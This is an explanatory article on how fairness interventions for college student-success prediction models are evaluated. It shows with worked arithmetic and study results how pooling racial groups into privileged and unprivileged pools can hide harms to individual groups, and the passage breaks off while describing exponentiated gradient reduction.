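# Why a fairness intervention can help one racial group and hurt another: evaluation beyond privileged and unprivileged groups

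## Predicting student success, and how its fairness is measured

A fairness intervention, often called bias mitigation, is a change that developers make to a prediction model's data, training or outputs to reduce differences between groups of people. To test whether an intervention works, researchers usually sort everyone in the data into a privileged pool and an unprivileged pool, then check whether the gap between them has narrowed. The privileged pool often combines White and Asian people, and the unprivileged pool combines Black, Hispanic and multiracial people. US higher education is a convenient place to study the effects of this pooling because colleges use prediction a good deal and degree completion rates differ between racial groups.

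### What a student-success model does

A student-success model predicts whether a student will reach some goal, such as passing a course, staying enrolled or finishing a degree. Developers give a learning algorithm the records of past students whose outcomes they know. The algorithm finds patterns that link facts about those students to their outcomes, and the resulting model applies the patterns to new students. The output is often a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the model picks a cutoff, and any score above it counts as a prediction of success.

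Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, built such models from a national survey that followed US students who were in 10th grade in 2002. They used 27 predictors common in this research, covering grades and college preparation, demographics, family socioeconomic status, and high school characteristics such as size and the share of pupils on free or reduced-price lunch. The models predicted whether a student would hold at least a bachelor's degree eight years after they were expected to finish high school.

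*Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026) describes other models that use more data, including activity in a college's online course system and scans of student ID cards at the gym or library. It also cites a public-records request which revealed that models from one vendor, EAB, often include race, age and gender alongside academic records and test scores.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2022 that colleges use scores of likely enrolment, financial need and likely success to guide marketing, financial aid and student retention. Vasquez and colleagues describe how colleges often flag students as "at risk" and steer them towards an adviser or a coach. Education Next's *Big Data on Campus* links the boom in prediction to pressure to raise completion rates, and reports that about two thirds of US states tie a college's funding to its students'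 outcomes.

It is hard to tell how many colleges make such predictions, and sources describe the usual figure differently. In a 2018 survey of nearly 1,000 institutions by Parnell and colleagues, 89% of respondents reported some investment in predictive analytics, according to Gándara and colleagues. Vasquez and colleagues cite the same survey as showing that 89% used it, which is a stronger claim. They also cite an estimate that about a third of four-year institutions had contracts with for-profit vendors by 2019. Those vendors' products are often proprietary, so outsiders can seldom check how they treat different groups. In a later poll by EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education, enrolment, student success and budgeting stood out as areas where colleges already use predictive analytics. No more than 13% of respondents in any area reported prescriptive analytics,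 which recommends an action. This suggests that staff still mostly decide what to do with a prediction.

That decision determines whether a prediction of success helps the student. An admissions office may reject an applicant because the model wrongly predicts failure. In advising, the same mistake may bring the student extra support, as Gándara and colleagues point out. Researchers still treat predicted success as the favourable outcome in every case, and fairness measures build on that convention.

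### The confusion matrix

Suppose a college uses a model to predict whether each of 100 students will finish, and 70 do. The model predicted success for 56 of those 70 and failure for the other 14. Of the 30 who did not finish, it predicted success for 12 and failure for 18. A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

| | Model predicts success | Model predicts failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
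| Student finishes | 56 (true positives) | 14 (false negatives) | 70 |
| Student does not finish | 12 (false positives) | 18 (true negatives) | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Four rates come out of it:

- The selection rate is the share of all students for whom the model predicts success: (56 + 12) / 100 = 68%.
- The true positive rate is the share of finishers for whom it predicts success: 56 / 70 = 80%.
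- The false negative rate is the share of finishers for whom it predicts failure: 14 / 70 = 20%. The true positive and false negative rates always add up to 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-finishers for whom it predicts success: 12 / 30 = 40%.

A false positive rate of 40% means that 40% of the students who failed had been predicted to succeed. It is easy to confuse with the share of predicted successes who failed, which here is about 18% (12 of 68 students).

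### Four measures of fairness

Gándara and colleagues use four measures of fairness between groups, chosen because the designers of most current interventions use these or similar measures. Each compares one or two of the rates above across groups. For example, suppose the same 100 students consist of a privileged group of 60, of whom 50 finish, and an unprivileged group of 40, of whom 20 finish.

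| | Privileged | Unprivileged | Gap (unprivileged minus privileged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 48 / 60 = 80% | 20 / 40 = 50% | −30 points |
| True positive rate | 42 / 50 = 84% | 14 / 20 = 70% | −14 points |
| False negative rate | 8 / 50 = 16% | 6 / 20 = 30% | +14 points |
| False positive rate | 6 / 10 = 60% | 6 / 20 = 30% | −30 points |

The formulas use the notation of *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). A is 1 for students in the privileged group and 0 for those in the unprivileged group. Y is the actual outcome and Ŷ is the predicted one, and both are 1 for success. Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is then the probability that a student is predicted to succeed, given that the student is in the unprivileged group.

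*Statistical parity* holds when selection rates are equal:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The example misses statistical parity by 30 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that actual outcomes play no part in this formula. A college could satisfy it by admitting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. A model that never made a mistake would violate it whenever the groups finish at different rates. In the example, such a model would select 83% of the privileged students and 50% of the unprivileged ones.

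*Equal opportunity* holds when false negative rates are equal, so that students who will in fact finish run the same risk of a wrong prediction of failure in either group:

Pr(Ŷ = 0 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Hardt and colleagues wrote the condition with true positive rates. The two versions are equivalent, but the gap changes sign, so the unprivileged group is 14 points lower on one rate and 14 points higher on the other. Readers of an equal opportunity chart therefore need to check which rate it plots.

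*Predictive equality* holds when false positive rates are equal:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) defines this measure for courts, where the "positive" decision is to detain a defendant, so a false positive does harm. For a college applicant, a false positive is closer to the benefit of the doubt. In the example, among students who will not finish, privileged students receive it twice as often as unprivileged students.

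*Equalized odds* is the strictest of the four about errors. It holds when true positive rates and false positive rates are both equal:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

A perfect model always passes this test, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues preferred it to statistical parity.

To score a violation of equalized odds, researchers have to combine two gaps into one number, and they do it in different ways. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's open-source toolkit AIF360, whose measures include the plain average of the two gaps. AIF360's current documentation also lists the average of their absolute values and the larger absolute value. In the example, the three measures come to −22, 22 and 30 points, respectively.

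The plain average can be zero even when neither rate is equal across the groups, for example when a true positive gap of −10 points is averaged with a false positive gap of +10 points. Chen and colleagues take the absolute value only after averaging, so the gaps can also cancel in their version. A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

### Where an intervention can act

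Developers can intervene before, during or after training. A pre-processing method changes the training data, for instance by giving extra weight to the records of unprivileged students who finished. An in-processing method changes the training process, often by adding a fairness measure as a constraint on the model. A post-processing method changes the trained model's predictions without changing the model, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed.

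In-processing is the most common approach in the research. Of the 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing; some used more than one. But post-processing has a practical advantage because, as Bellamy and colleagues note, a developer can apply it to an existing model without retraining.

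These examples all depend on a label that assigns each student to a group. In much of the available software, that label has two values.

### Where the two groups come from

The mathematics allows more than two groups. Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds for attributes with any number of values, but concentrated on the two-valued case because, in their view, it contains the main conceptual and technical difficulties. Using two groups is also convenient because there is only one gap to report, whereas five groups produce ten pairwise gaps that somebody has to decide how to combine. When Chen and colleagues consider sex and race together, they take the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups, but their worked example still divides race into white and non-white.

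Toolkits then built the two-way split into their inputs. Bellamy and colleagues define a privileged group as one that has historically been at a systematic advantage, and users of AIF360 specify which values of an attribute count as privileged when they load their data. The toolkit's main class for measuring a model's fairness takes two lists, one of privileged groups and one of unprivileged groups. Either list can contain several groups. A researcher who enters White and Asian students on one list gets a single true positive rate for both, and the standard gaps compare one list with the other. (The same class does include a few measures that compare all the groups separately.)

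Pooling affects the intervention as well as the score. For example, one pre-processing method reweights training records by group and outcome. If the group label has only two values, every Black, Hispanic or multiracial student who finished receives the same extra weight, no matter how differently the model treated them before.

Some methods accept more than two groups, but users may struggle to find out which. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 implementations of fairness interventions across five toolkits. For 13 of them, they found no clear statement of which groupings the method could handle, and only examples with two-valued attributes. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing interventions, objects to dividing people into only two groups because the "disadvantaged" group may contain subgroups that face much less bias than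 others.

When the software requires two groups, a researcher with five racial categories has to assign each category to one of them. Asian students are the hardest to place, and Gándara and colleagues grouped them with White students because of their higher average attainment. In their data, which covered only students who had attended a four-year institution, 72.8% of students in the category "Asian, Hawaiian/Pacific Islander" had earned a bachelor's degree, compared with 71.8% of White students, 63.3% of Hispanic students, 63.3% of students of more than one race and 55.9% of Black students. Earlier work that they review also grouped Asian and White students together, separately from "underrepresented minority" students.

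Gándara and colleagues write that Asian students' experience of race is distinct from that of White students and that the category covers a diverse population, so they call the group "advantaged" only in a statistical sense and only within education. This matters because some communities within the category, which in these data also includes Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, may have low attainment despite the high average. Bellamy and colleagues also define privilege by historical advantage, whereas the case for pooling Asian with White students is based on present outcomes, and a group can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

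The unprivileged pool is no more uniform. In these data, Hispanic students' attainment is 7.5 points higher than Black students' and 8.4 points lower than White students', so the gap within the pool is nearly as large as one of the gaps that pooling is meant to measure. An intervention could affect Black and Hispanic students quite differently, or White and Asian students, and the pooled score would record only the net effect. When the gap between the two pools shrinks, the number that researchers most often report therefore doesn't show what happened to each group inside them.

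## The arithmetic: how a pooled gap can shrink while a subgroup loses

### A pooled rate is a weighted average

A pool's true positive rate is an average of its subgroups' own rates, in which subgroups with more finishers count for more. For a pool of Black and Hispanic students:

TPR(pool) = w₁ × TPR(Black) + w₂ × TPR(Hispanic)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two subgroups' shares of the pool's finishers, which add up to 1. Selection rates and false positive rates work the same way, but selection rates are weighted by shares of all students and false positive rates by shares of non-finishers.

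To close the gap between two pools, an intervention only has to make their average rates equal. If each pool contains two subgroups, this places one constraint on four rates, so the rates within a pool can still move in opposite directions.

This invented example has 1,000 students (400 White, 100 Asian, 250 Black and 250 Hispanic), all of whom finish. The table shows how many students in each group the model correctly predicts will succeed, before and after an intervention.

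| | Finishers | Before | After | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 360 (90%) | 344 (86%) | −4 points |
| Asian | 100 | 95 (95%) | 95 (95%) | 0 |
| Black | 250 | 200 (80%) | 190 (76%) | −4 points |
| Hispanic | 250 | 200 (80%) | 230 (92%) | +12 points |
| Privileged pool | 500 | 455 (91%) | 439 (87.8%) | −3.2 points |
| Unprivileged pool | 500 | 400 (80%) | 420 (84%) | +4 points |

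The intervention cuts the pooled gap by about two thirds, from 11 points to 3.8. The unprivileged pool's own rate also rises, and the model now recognises 859 finishers instead of 855. A report on the two pools would show these improvements but not the losses for Black students. The model now wrongly predicts failure for 60 Black finishers instead of 50. Black students are still 10 points behind White students, because both groups lost 4 points, and they are now 16 points behind Hispanic students, with whom they started level. The largest gap, between Black and Asian students, has grown from 15 points to 19.

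This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a training algorithm minimises errors subject to a limit on the pooled gap. It will raise the unprivileged pool's rate where doing so adds the fewest errors. If raising the rate for Hispanic students adds fewer errors than raising it for Black students, the limit does not require the algorithm to do both.

The weights also determine how much a subgroup's loss changes the pooled rate. The 4-point drop for White students lowers the privileged pool's rate by 3.2 points, but the same drop for Asian students would have lowered it by only 0.8 points. *FairReL* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfakes, notes that majority subgroups similarly dominate overall performance scores, so it also reports an average that gives each subgroup equal weight.

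Pooled rates can change when no subgroup's rate does. If Asian students made up 60% of the privileged pool's finishers instead of 20%, the pool's starting rate would be 93% and the gap 13 points, with the model's predictions unchanged. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, give a well-known real example of how weights affect pooled rates. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Yet women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments they show. Women had applied more often to departments that accepted few people, which lowered their overall rate. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A comparison of pooled gaps between two colleges, or two years at one college, can therefore partly reflect who was in the pools.

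### What the common summaries leave out

*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to summarise fairness across several groups. The choice matters a good deal, so the next table applies several summaries to the example and to a second intervention that lowers the White and Asian rates to 80% and changes nothing else. The second intervention is an example of levelling down, where the gap closes only because the better-off groups do worse. All figures except the last row are in percentage points.

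| Summary | Before | After the first intervention | After levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled gap | 11.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| White students against the rest | +7.5 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Asian students against the rest | +10.6 | +10.1 | 0 |
| Black students against the rest | −7.3 | −13.2 | 0 |
| Hispanic students against the rest | −7.3 | +8.1 | 0 |
| Sum of the groups' distances from the overall rate | 25.0 | 25.2 | 0 |
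| Largest shortfall compared with White students | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Largest gap | 15 | 19 | 0 |
| Worst-off group's rate | 80% | 76% | 80% |

Depending on the row, the first intervention made things much better, made no difference or made things worse.

If researchers report only the absolute value of the pooled gap, they also hide which pool is ahead. An intervention that turns an 11-point deficit for the unprivileged pool into an 11-point lead then appears to have had no effect.

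Comparing each group with everyone else reveals the harm to Black students, and the sign of the gap shows who is behind. But the gap changes when either the group's own rate or everyone else's rate changes. Black students' rate fell by 4 points, but their gap widened by 5.9 because the rate for everyone else rose by 1.9. The Asian gap narrowed slightly although the Asian rate stayed at 95%. For a more extreme case, suppose an intervention lowered only the White rate, from 90% to 70%. Black students would go from 7.3 points behind everyone else to 3.3 points ahead, although no Black student's prediction would have improved. Readers therefore need to see each group's own rate alongside its gap.

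Adding up the groups' distances from the overall rate, as *FairReL* does for false positive rates, has a different problem. White students moved towards the overall rate while Black students moved away from it, and the two changes nearly cancel. The kidney disease paper compares each group with a reference group, then takes both the average and the maximum of the differences. The average can be worse than the sum. With White students as the reference, the average shortfall in the example goes from 5 points to −1.7, which looks close to fair, because the leads of Asian and Hispanic students offset the 10-point shortfall of Black students. The maximum shortfall stays at 10 points.

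The largest gap does register the harm, but it depends on only two groups. White students could have fallen to 80% without affecting it at all. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, highlights the largest gap as a check on whether the overall figure was representative. It also gives the rates for each subgroup and declines to merge them into one fairness score, since merging would recreate the problem that the audit was meant to expose. (It tests every pair of groups as well, because small groups can produce large gaps by chance.)

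Only the worst-off group's rate shows that levelling down helped nobody, since it was 80% both before and after. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects to levelling down for this reason, as it takes something valuable from one group without giving it to another. But the worst-off group's rate doesn't show the harm to the 55 White and Asian finishers for whom the model now wrongly predicts failure, or whether the same group is worst off before and after.

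A gap can also be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the choice matters most when the rates are low. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe two groups that receive a service at rates of 40% and 1%. If both rates rise by one point, the difference stays at 39 points, but the better-off group goes from being 40 times as likely to receive the service to about 20 times. They also modelled housing for people in one city's shelters, assuming that families came first and that only 5% of people could get a place. Refugees, who were more often in families, had a 5.5% chance and everyone else had 4.4%. An official might dismiss a gap of about one point, while a person waiting for housing might care more that refugees' chances were 26% higher. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, reports ratios of selection rates because the difference between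 the rates approaches zero as the rates themselves do.

I would not trust any one of these summaries alone.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Pooling also happens when researchers examine one attribute at a time. The pool "women" includes Black women and white women, and the pool "Black people" includes Black women and Black men. A model can treat these pools equally and still treat the subgroups at their intersections very differently.

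Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side. In their toy case, half the population is Black and half white, half of each race is male, and the model selects only Black men and white women. The selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
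| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex find no gap. If everyone has a 50% chance of actually succeeding, regardless of race or sex, the model also satisfies equal opportunity on each attribute alone, even though it predicts failure for every Black woman who would have succeeded.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, connect the toy case to *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, as opposed to Black people or women, partly because the judge worried about how many new protected classes might follow.

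Real models are unlikely to be as extreme as the toy case, but gerrymandering can happen without anyone arranging it. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained models on four datasets, covering crime in US communities, bar exam results, adult incomes and student course grades. They equalised false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then searched for subgroups that the models still treated differently. On three of the datasets, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained with the subgroups in mind. On the bar exam data, fairness on single attributes largely produced subgroup fairness too. On the course grades, reducing unfairness on single attributes had no consistent relationship with unfairness to subgroups, but that dataset had only 396 students and its protected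 attributes did not include race. The researchers measured all the results on the training data, so the experiment shows that the problem can arise in ordinary data but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### A definition of subgroup fairness

To rule out gerrymandering, Kearns and colleagues start with a collection of subgroups G, such as every combination of race and sex. For statistical parity, a model is γ-fair if every subgroup g in the collection satisfies:

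Pr(g) × |Pr(Ŷ = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

Pr(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, and the other factor is how far its selection rate is from the overall rate. In the toy case, Black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while women as a whole score 0. The version for predictive equality uses false positive rates instead of selection rates, and replaces Pr(g) with the share of the population who are in the subgroup and do not succeed.

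The tolerance γ is hard to interpret without the subgroup's size. A score of 0.02 can mean a 20-point difference for a tenth of the population or a 4-point difference for half of it. Hsu and colleagues describe weighting by size as a concession to statistics, since estimates for small groups are less accurate. This is a large concession, because with γ set at 0.01, a model could reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and still pass.

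Small violations can also add up. If ten separate subgroups each make up 1% of the population and each have a selection rate 40 percentage points below the overall rate, each scores 0.004, but the ten together score 0.04. An auditor should therefore check broad groups as well as narrow ones. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) monitors both, on the grounds that fairness on single attributes does not guarantee subgroup fairness, and that subgroup fairness may not ensure fairness on single attributes when some subgroups are very sparse.

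### Why it is hard to audit every subgroup

Five racial groups, two sexes and four income bands make 40 combinations, and a computer can calculate every rate almost instantly. Checking every combination gets harder as attributes are added, because ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 full combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Kearns and colleagues also consider subgroups made up of everyone above a cutoff on some weighted score of their attributes, and there can be infinitely many of those.

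An auditor would like to find a badly treated subgroup without checking them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that a reliable way to do this would also solve a learning problem believed to be intractable. If a model selects half the population, an auditor could try to guess its decisions from protected attributes alone. When the model treats a sizeable subgroup differently, knowing who belongs to that subgroup allows better guesses than tossing a coin. In the toy case, guessing "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, any rule that beats the coin toss picks out people whom the model treats differently from the rest. Finding an unfairly treated subgroup is therefore essentially the same task as finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions. This task is called weak agnostic learning, where "agnostic" means that no rule has to fit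 the data perfectly.

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows that even when some combination of attributes correctly labels 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a weighted score and cutoff that correctly label 51%. No algorithm can always do this in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI proof that 3-SAT, a central problem in this area, does not require exponential time. The algorithm it describes is still far slower than polynomial, so it would not change the hardness result.

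These are worst-case results, and real data might be easier to audit. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow a bell curve, with subgroups that lie on one side of a dividing line. When the line has to pass through the average of the data, they found an efficient audit that is approximately right. When the line can be anywhere, they proved that no efficient audit can guarantee anything useful, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that even when the line passes through the average, there is a limit to how fast the precision of efficient audits can improve as the number of attributes grows.

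In practice, auditors can search for badly treated subgroups with ordinary methods such as linear regression, as Kearns and colleagues did in their experiments. They can directly check any subgroup the search finds, but a search that finds none may have missed one. A college that wants to compare five racial groups doesn't need to search, because it can calculate all five rates.

### When one group's gain has to be another's loss

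In the worked example, Hispanic students gained while Black and White students lost. One group's gain requires a loss elsewhere only if the number of favourable predictions is fixed.

Suppose a college has a set number of places. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, write the constraint for two groups, and it extends directly to more:

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … = σ

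Each p is a group's share of the applicants, each s is its selection rate, and σ is the share of all applicants whom the college can admit. Since σ is fixed, any rise in one group's selection rate requires a fall in another's. The constraint also limits how high a group's rate can be. If the college can admit 10% of applicants, a group that makes up a quarter of the applicants cannot have a selection rate above 40%, even if it receives every place.

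When one group takes places from another, the drop in the losing group's selection rate depends on that group's size. Among 1,000 applicants in the same proportions as before (400 White, 100 Asian, 250 Black and 250 Hispanic), raising the Hispanic selection rate by 12 points takes 30 places. If all 30 come from White applicants, the White rate falls by 7.5 points. The Black rate would fall by 12 points if they all came from Black applicants, and the Asian rate by 30 points if they all came from Asian applicants.

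But a cap does not force a loss on any particular subgroup. If an intervention moves 20 places from the privileged pool to the unprivileged pool, Black and Hispanic applicants can gain 10 each, or Hispanic applicants can gain 30 while Black applicants lose 10. Both outcomes use the same number of places and have the same effect on the pooled gap in selection rates.

A cap on selections also does not determine how many of them are correct. In the confusion matrix earlier, the model predicted success for 68 students, of whom 56 finished and 12 did not. A more accurate model could select the same number of students but include 60 who finished and 8 who did not. Better predictions can therefore raise the true positive rate in every group at once, even though the cap prevents all the selection rates from rising together.

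The rule for allocating places also matters. Moon and Guha analyse services that rank people into categories and serve the highest category first, as schools may do when they offer support to students at risk of dropping out. Suppose 20 places remain for a category of 50 students, giving each a 40% chance. If five more students join a higher category, only 15 places remain and the chance drops to 30%, although nothing about those 50 students has changed and the higher categories lose nothing. If each category instead has a fixed share of the places, and unused places stay unused, growth in one category does not affect the others.

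Under a cap, helping the worst-off group as much as possible also leads to equal rates across groups. *OxonFair* gives the example of a clinic that can offer follow-up appointments to at most 40% of patients and wants to maximise the true positive rate of the worst-off group. As long as one group is behind, the clinic can raise the lowest rate by moving appointments to that group from one that is ahead, which lowers the better-off group's rate, so the best solution has equal rates.

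Without a cap, a college that uses a separate cutoff for each group could lower the cutoffs for Black and Hispanic students until both groups' true positive rates reached 91%, and leave the White and Asian cutoffs alone. In the worked example, this would close the pooled gap completely, and no finisher would lose a correct prediction. It would also produce more false positives, because lower cutoffs let through some students who will not finish.

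## An experiment on four interventions with college students' data

Gándara, Anahideh, Ison and Picchiarini (*AERA Open*, 2024) tested four interventions on real students' records and measured the results for the privileged and unprivileged pools and for each racial group. In an earlier draft, they used a different sample and were more pessimistic about the interventions, so comparing the two versions gives some idea of how stable the results are.

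### Design

The data come from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, the national survey described earlier. The survey has records for 15,244 students, but the analysis covered only those who had attended a four-year institution.

The researchers tried four common types of model. A decision tree sorts students with a series of questions about their predictors, and a random forest combines the predictions of many such trees. Logistic regression estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the predictors. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates students who finished from those who did not.

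Each model was trained on a random 80% of the students and tested on the other 20%. The researchers repeated this with 30 random splits, because a single split might put unusual students in the test set. They then calculated the four fairness measures both by comparing each racial group with everyone else and by comparing the privileged pool with the unprivileged pool.

The interventions distinguished only the two pooled groups, although the experiment evaluated five groups. According to the draft, the methods required the researchers to name a privileged and an unprivileged group and to treat race as having two values. This applies to reweighting too, and AIF360's version takes these two groups as inputs.

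### Predictions before any intervention

Without an intervention, the models treated the groups very differently:

| | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 89% | 84% | 60% | 61% |
| False negative rate | 6% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 73% | 65% | 33% | 28% |

Among students who finished, Hispanic students were more than three times as likely as Asian students to be wrongly predicted to fail. Among those who did not finish, the models predicted success for most White and Asian students but for only about three in ten Black and Hispanic students.

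Combining these rates with the groups' attainment rates gives an estimate of how many students received a wrong prediction. Out of 100 Black students, about 11 finished after the model had predicted failure, and about 15 failed to finish after it had predicted success. For 100 Asian students, the figures are about 4 and 20. The total is roughly a quarter of students in all four groups, so overall accuracy hardly differs. But wrong predictions of success make up a larger share of the mistakes for White and Asian students than for the other two groups, which a college would miss if it compared only accuracy.

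Pooling also hides some differences at this stage. White finishers were twice as likely as Asian finishers to be wrongly predicted to fail, but their pooled rate would be about 11%, close to the White rate, because White students are a large majority of the pool. The draft also reports that decision trees and random forests were about equally unfair to Black and Hispanic students, while logistic regression and support vector machines were more unfair to Black students. The pooled results show only that all four models were unfair to the unprivileged pool.

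### Reweighting

Reweighting is a pre-processing method. It gives some students' records more influence on training than others, so that race and outcome are no longer related in the weighted data. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*, calculate the weight for a record from group g with outcome y as:

W(g, y) = Pr(g) × Pr(Y = y) / Pr(g and Y = y)

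The numerator is how common such records would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common they actually are. In their example, five women and five men apply for jobs, and six of the ten succeed. If sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. They make up only 20%, so each receives a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Unsuccessful women receive 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, both sexes have a success rate of 60%.

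The formula gives each student who finished a weight equal to the overall completion rate divided by the completion rate of that student's group. Each student who didn't finish gets a weight equal to the overall non-completion rate divided by the group's non-completion rate. Training then proceeds as usual, except that a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.5 counts 1.5 times as much as one on a record with a weight of 1.

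The trouble with pooling is that "the group's own rate" becomes the pool's rate. Suppose the unprivileged pool has equal numbers of Black and Hispanic students, with the attainment rates that Gándara and colleagues report (55.9% and 63.3%), and that the overall rate is 69%. The pool's rate is then 59.6%, so:

- every finisher in the pool receives a weight of 0.69 / 0.596 = 1.158;
- every non-finisher in the pool receives a weight of 0.31 / 0.404 = 0.767.

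Of 1,000 Black students, the 559 finishers now count as 647 and the 441 non-finishers count as 338, so the weighted completion rate is 647 / 985 = 65.7%. The same calculation for Hispanic students gives 72.2%.

| | Actual rate | With shared weights | With separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 55.9% | 65.7% | 69% |
| Hispanic | 63.3% | 72.2% | 69% |
| Both together | 59.6% | 69% | 69% |

The pool reaches its 69% target exactly, but Black students fall 3.3 points short and Hispanic students exceed it by 3.2. The gap between them barely changes, from 7.4 points to 6.6, because shared weights multiply the ratio of finishers to non-finishers by the same factor in both groups, about 1.5. The ratio therefore remains 36% higher for Hispanic students than for Black students. For each group to reach 69%, Black finishers would need a weight of 1.234 and Hispanic finishers a weight of 1.090.

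Pooling does less damage in the privileged group, where White and Asian students have almost the same attainment rate. Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, used the same survey and found that White students made up 66% of those who had attended a four-year institution and Asian students 11%. With those shares, shared weights would bring the attainment rate to 68.8% for White students and 69.9% for Asian students.

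Even perfect weights would not guarantee equal predictions. They balance the outcomes in the training data, but the model still bases its predictions on grades, test scores and credits. Anahideh and colleagues found lower medians on all three for Black and Hispanic students. A model that links high grades to success will therefore still predict success less often for groups with lower grades, although the weights may reduce the difference.

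### The disparate impact remover

The disparate impact remover is also a pre-processing method, but it changes the predictors and leaves the outcomes alone. The idea is that if Black and White students' test scores follow different distributions, a model can use the scores partly as a stand-in for race. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) describes how to remove that information one predictor at a time:

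1. Rank each person within their own group. A student might be at the 80th percentile of Black students' test scores.
2. Find the score at that percentile in every group, and take the median of those scores.
3. Replace the student's score with this median.

The paper illustrates this with invented SAT scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 were each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both now score 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, so the model can still separate stronger applicants from weaker ones.

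A full repair can make predictions less accurate, so developers can choose a partial one. In the version that works directly on scores, a half repair would move the woman from 750 to 687.5 and the man from 500 to 562.5.

When the method receives only two groups, it ranks each Black student among all the students in the unprivileged pool. Suppose that pool has equal numbers of Black and Hispanic students, who average 50 and 56 on a test, while the privileged pool averages 63. If scores are spread the same way in both pools, the repair adds 5 points to every unprivileged student's score and subtracts 5 from every privileged student's. Both pools now average 58, but Black students average 55 and Hispanic students 61. The two groups are still 6 points apart, so a model can still use the score to distinguish between them.

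The method does not require this. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* allows any number of groups and suggests using combinations of attributes when several need protection. In its own test on a firefighters' promotion exam, however, it grouped Black and Hispanic test takers as "non-white".

The remover ignores the outcome being predicted and is designed to achieve statistical parity, so there is no particular reason to expect it to equalise false negative or false positive rates.

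### Exponentiated gradient reduction

Exponentiated gradient reduction is an in-processing method that trains a series of models and penalises them for unfairness. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start with a list of constraints. For statistical parity, each constraint limits how far a group's selection rate may be from the overall rate. The method then tries to find the lowest error rate that satisfies them all, by balancing two quantities:

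L = error rate + λ₁ × (violation of constraint 1) + λ₂ × (violation of constraint 2) + …

Each λ is a price for breaking one of the constraints. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player picks the model to make L as small as possible and the other sets the prices to make L as large as possible. The total of the prices has an upper limit. The game proceeds as follows:

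1. Start with the same price on every constraint.
2. Convert the prices into a cost for each possible prediction about each student, and train a model that minimises the total cost.
3. Measure how far the model breaks each constraint. Raise the prices of constraints that it breaks and lower the prices of those it satisfies with room to spare. The changes are exponential, so the price of a constraint that models keep breaking grows quickly.
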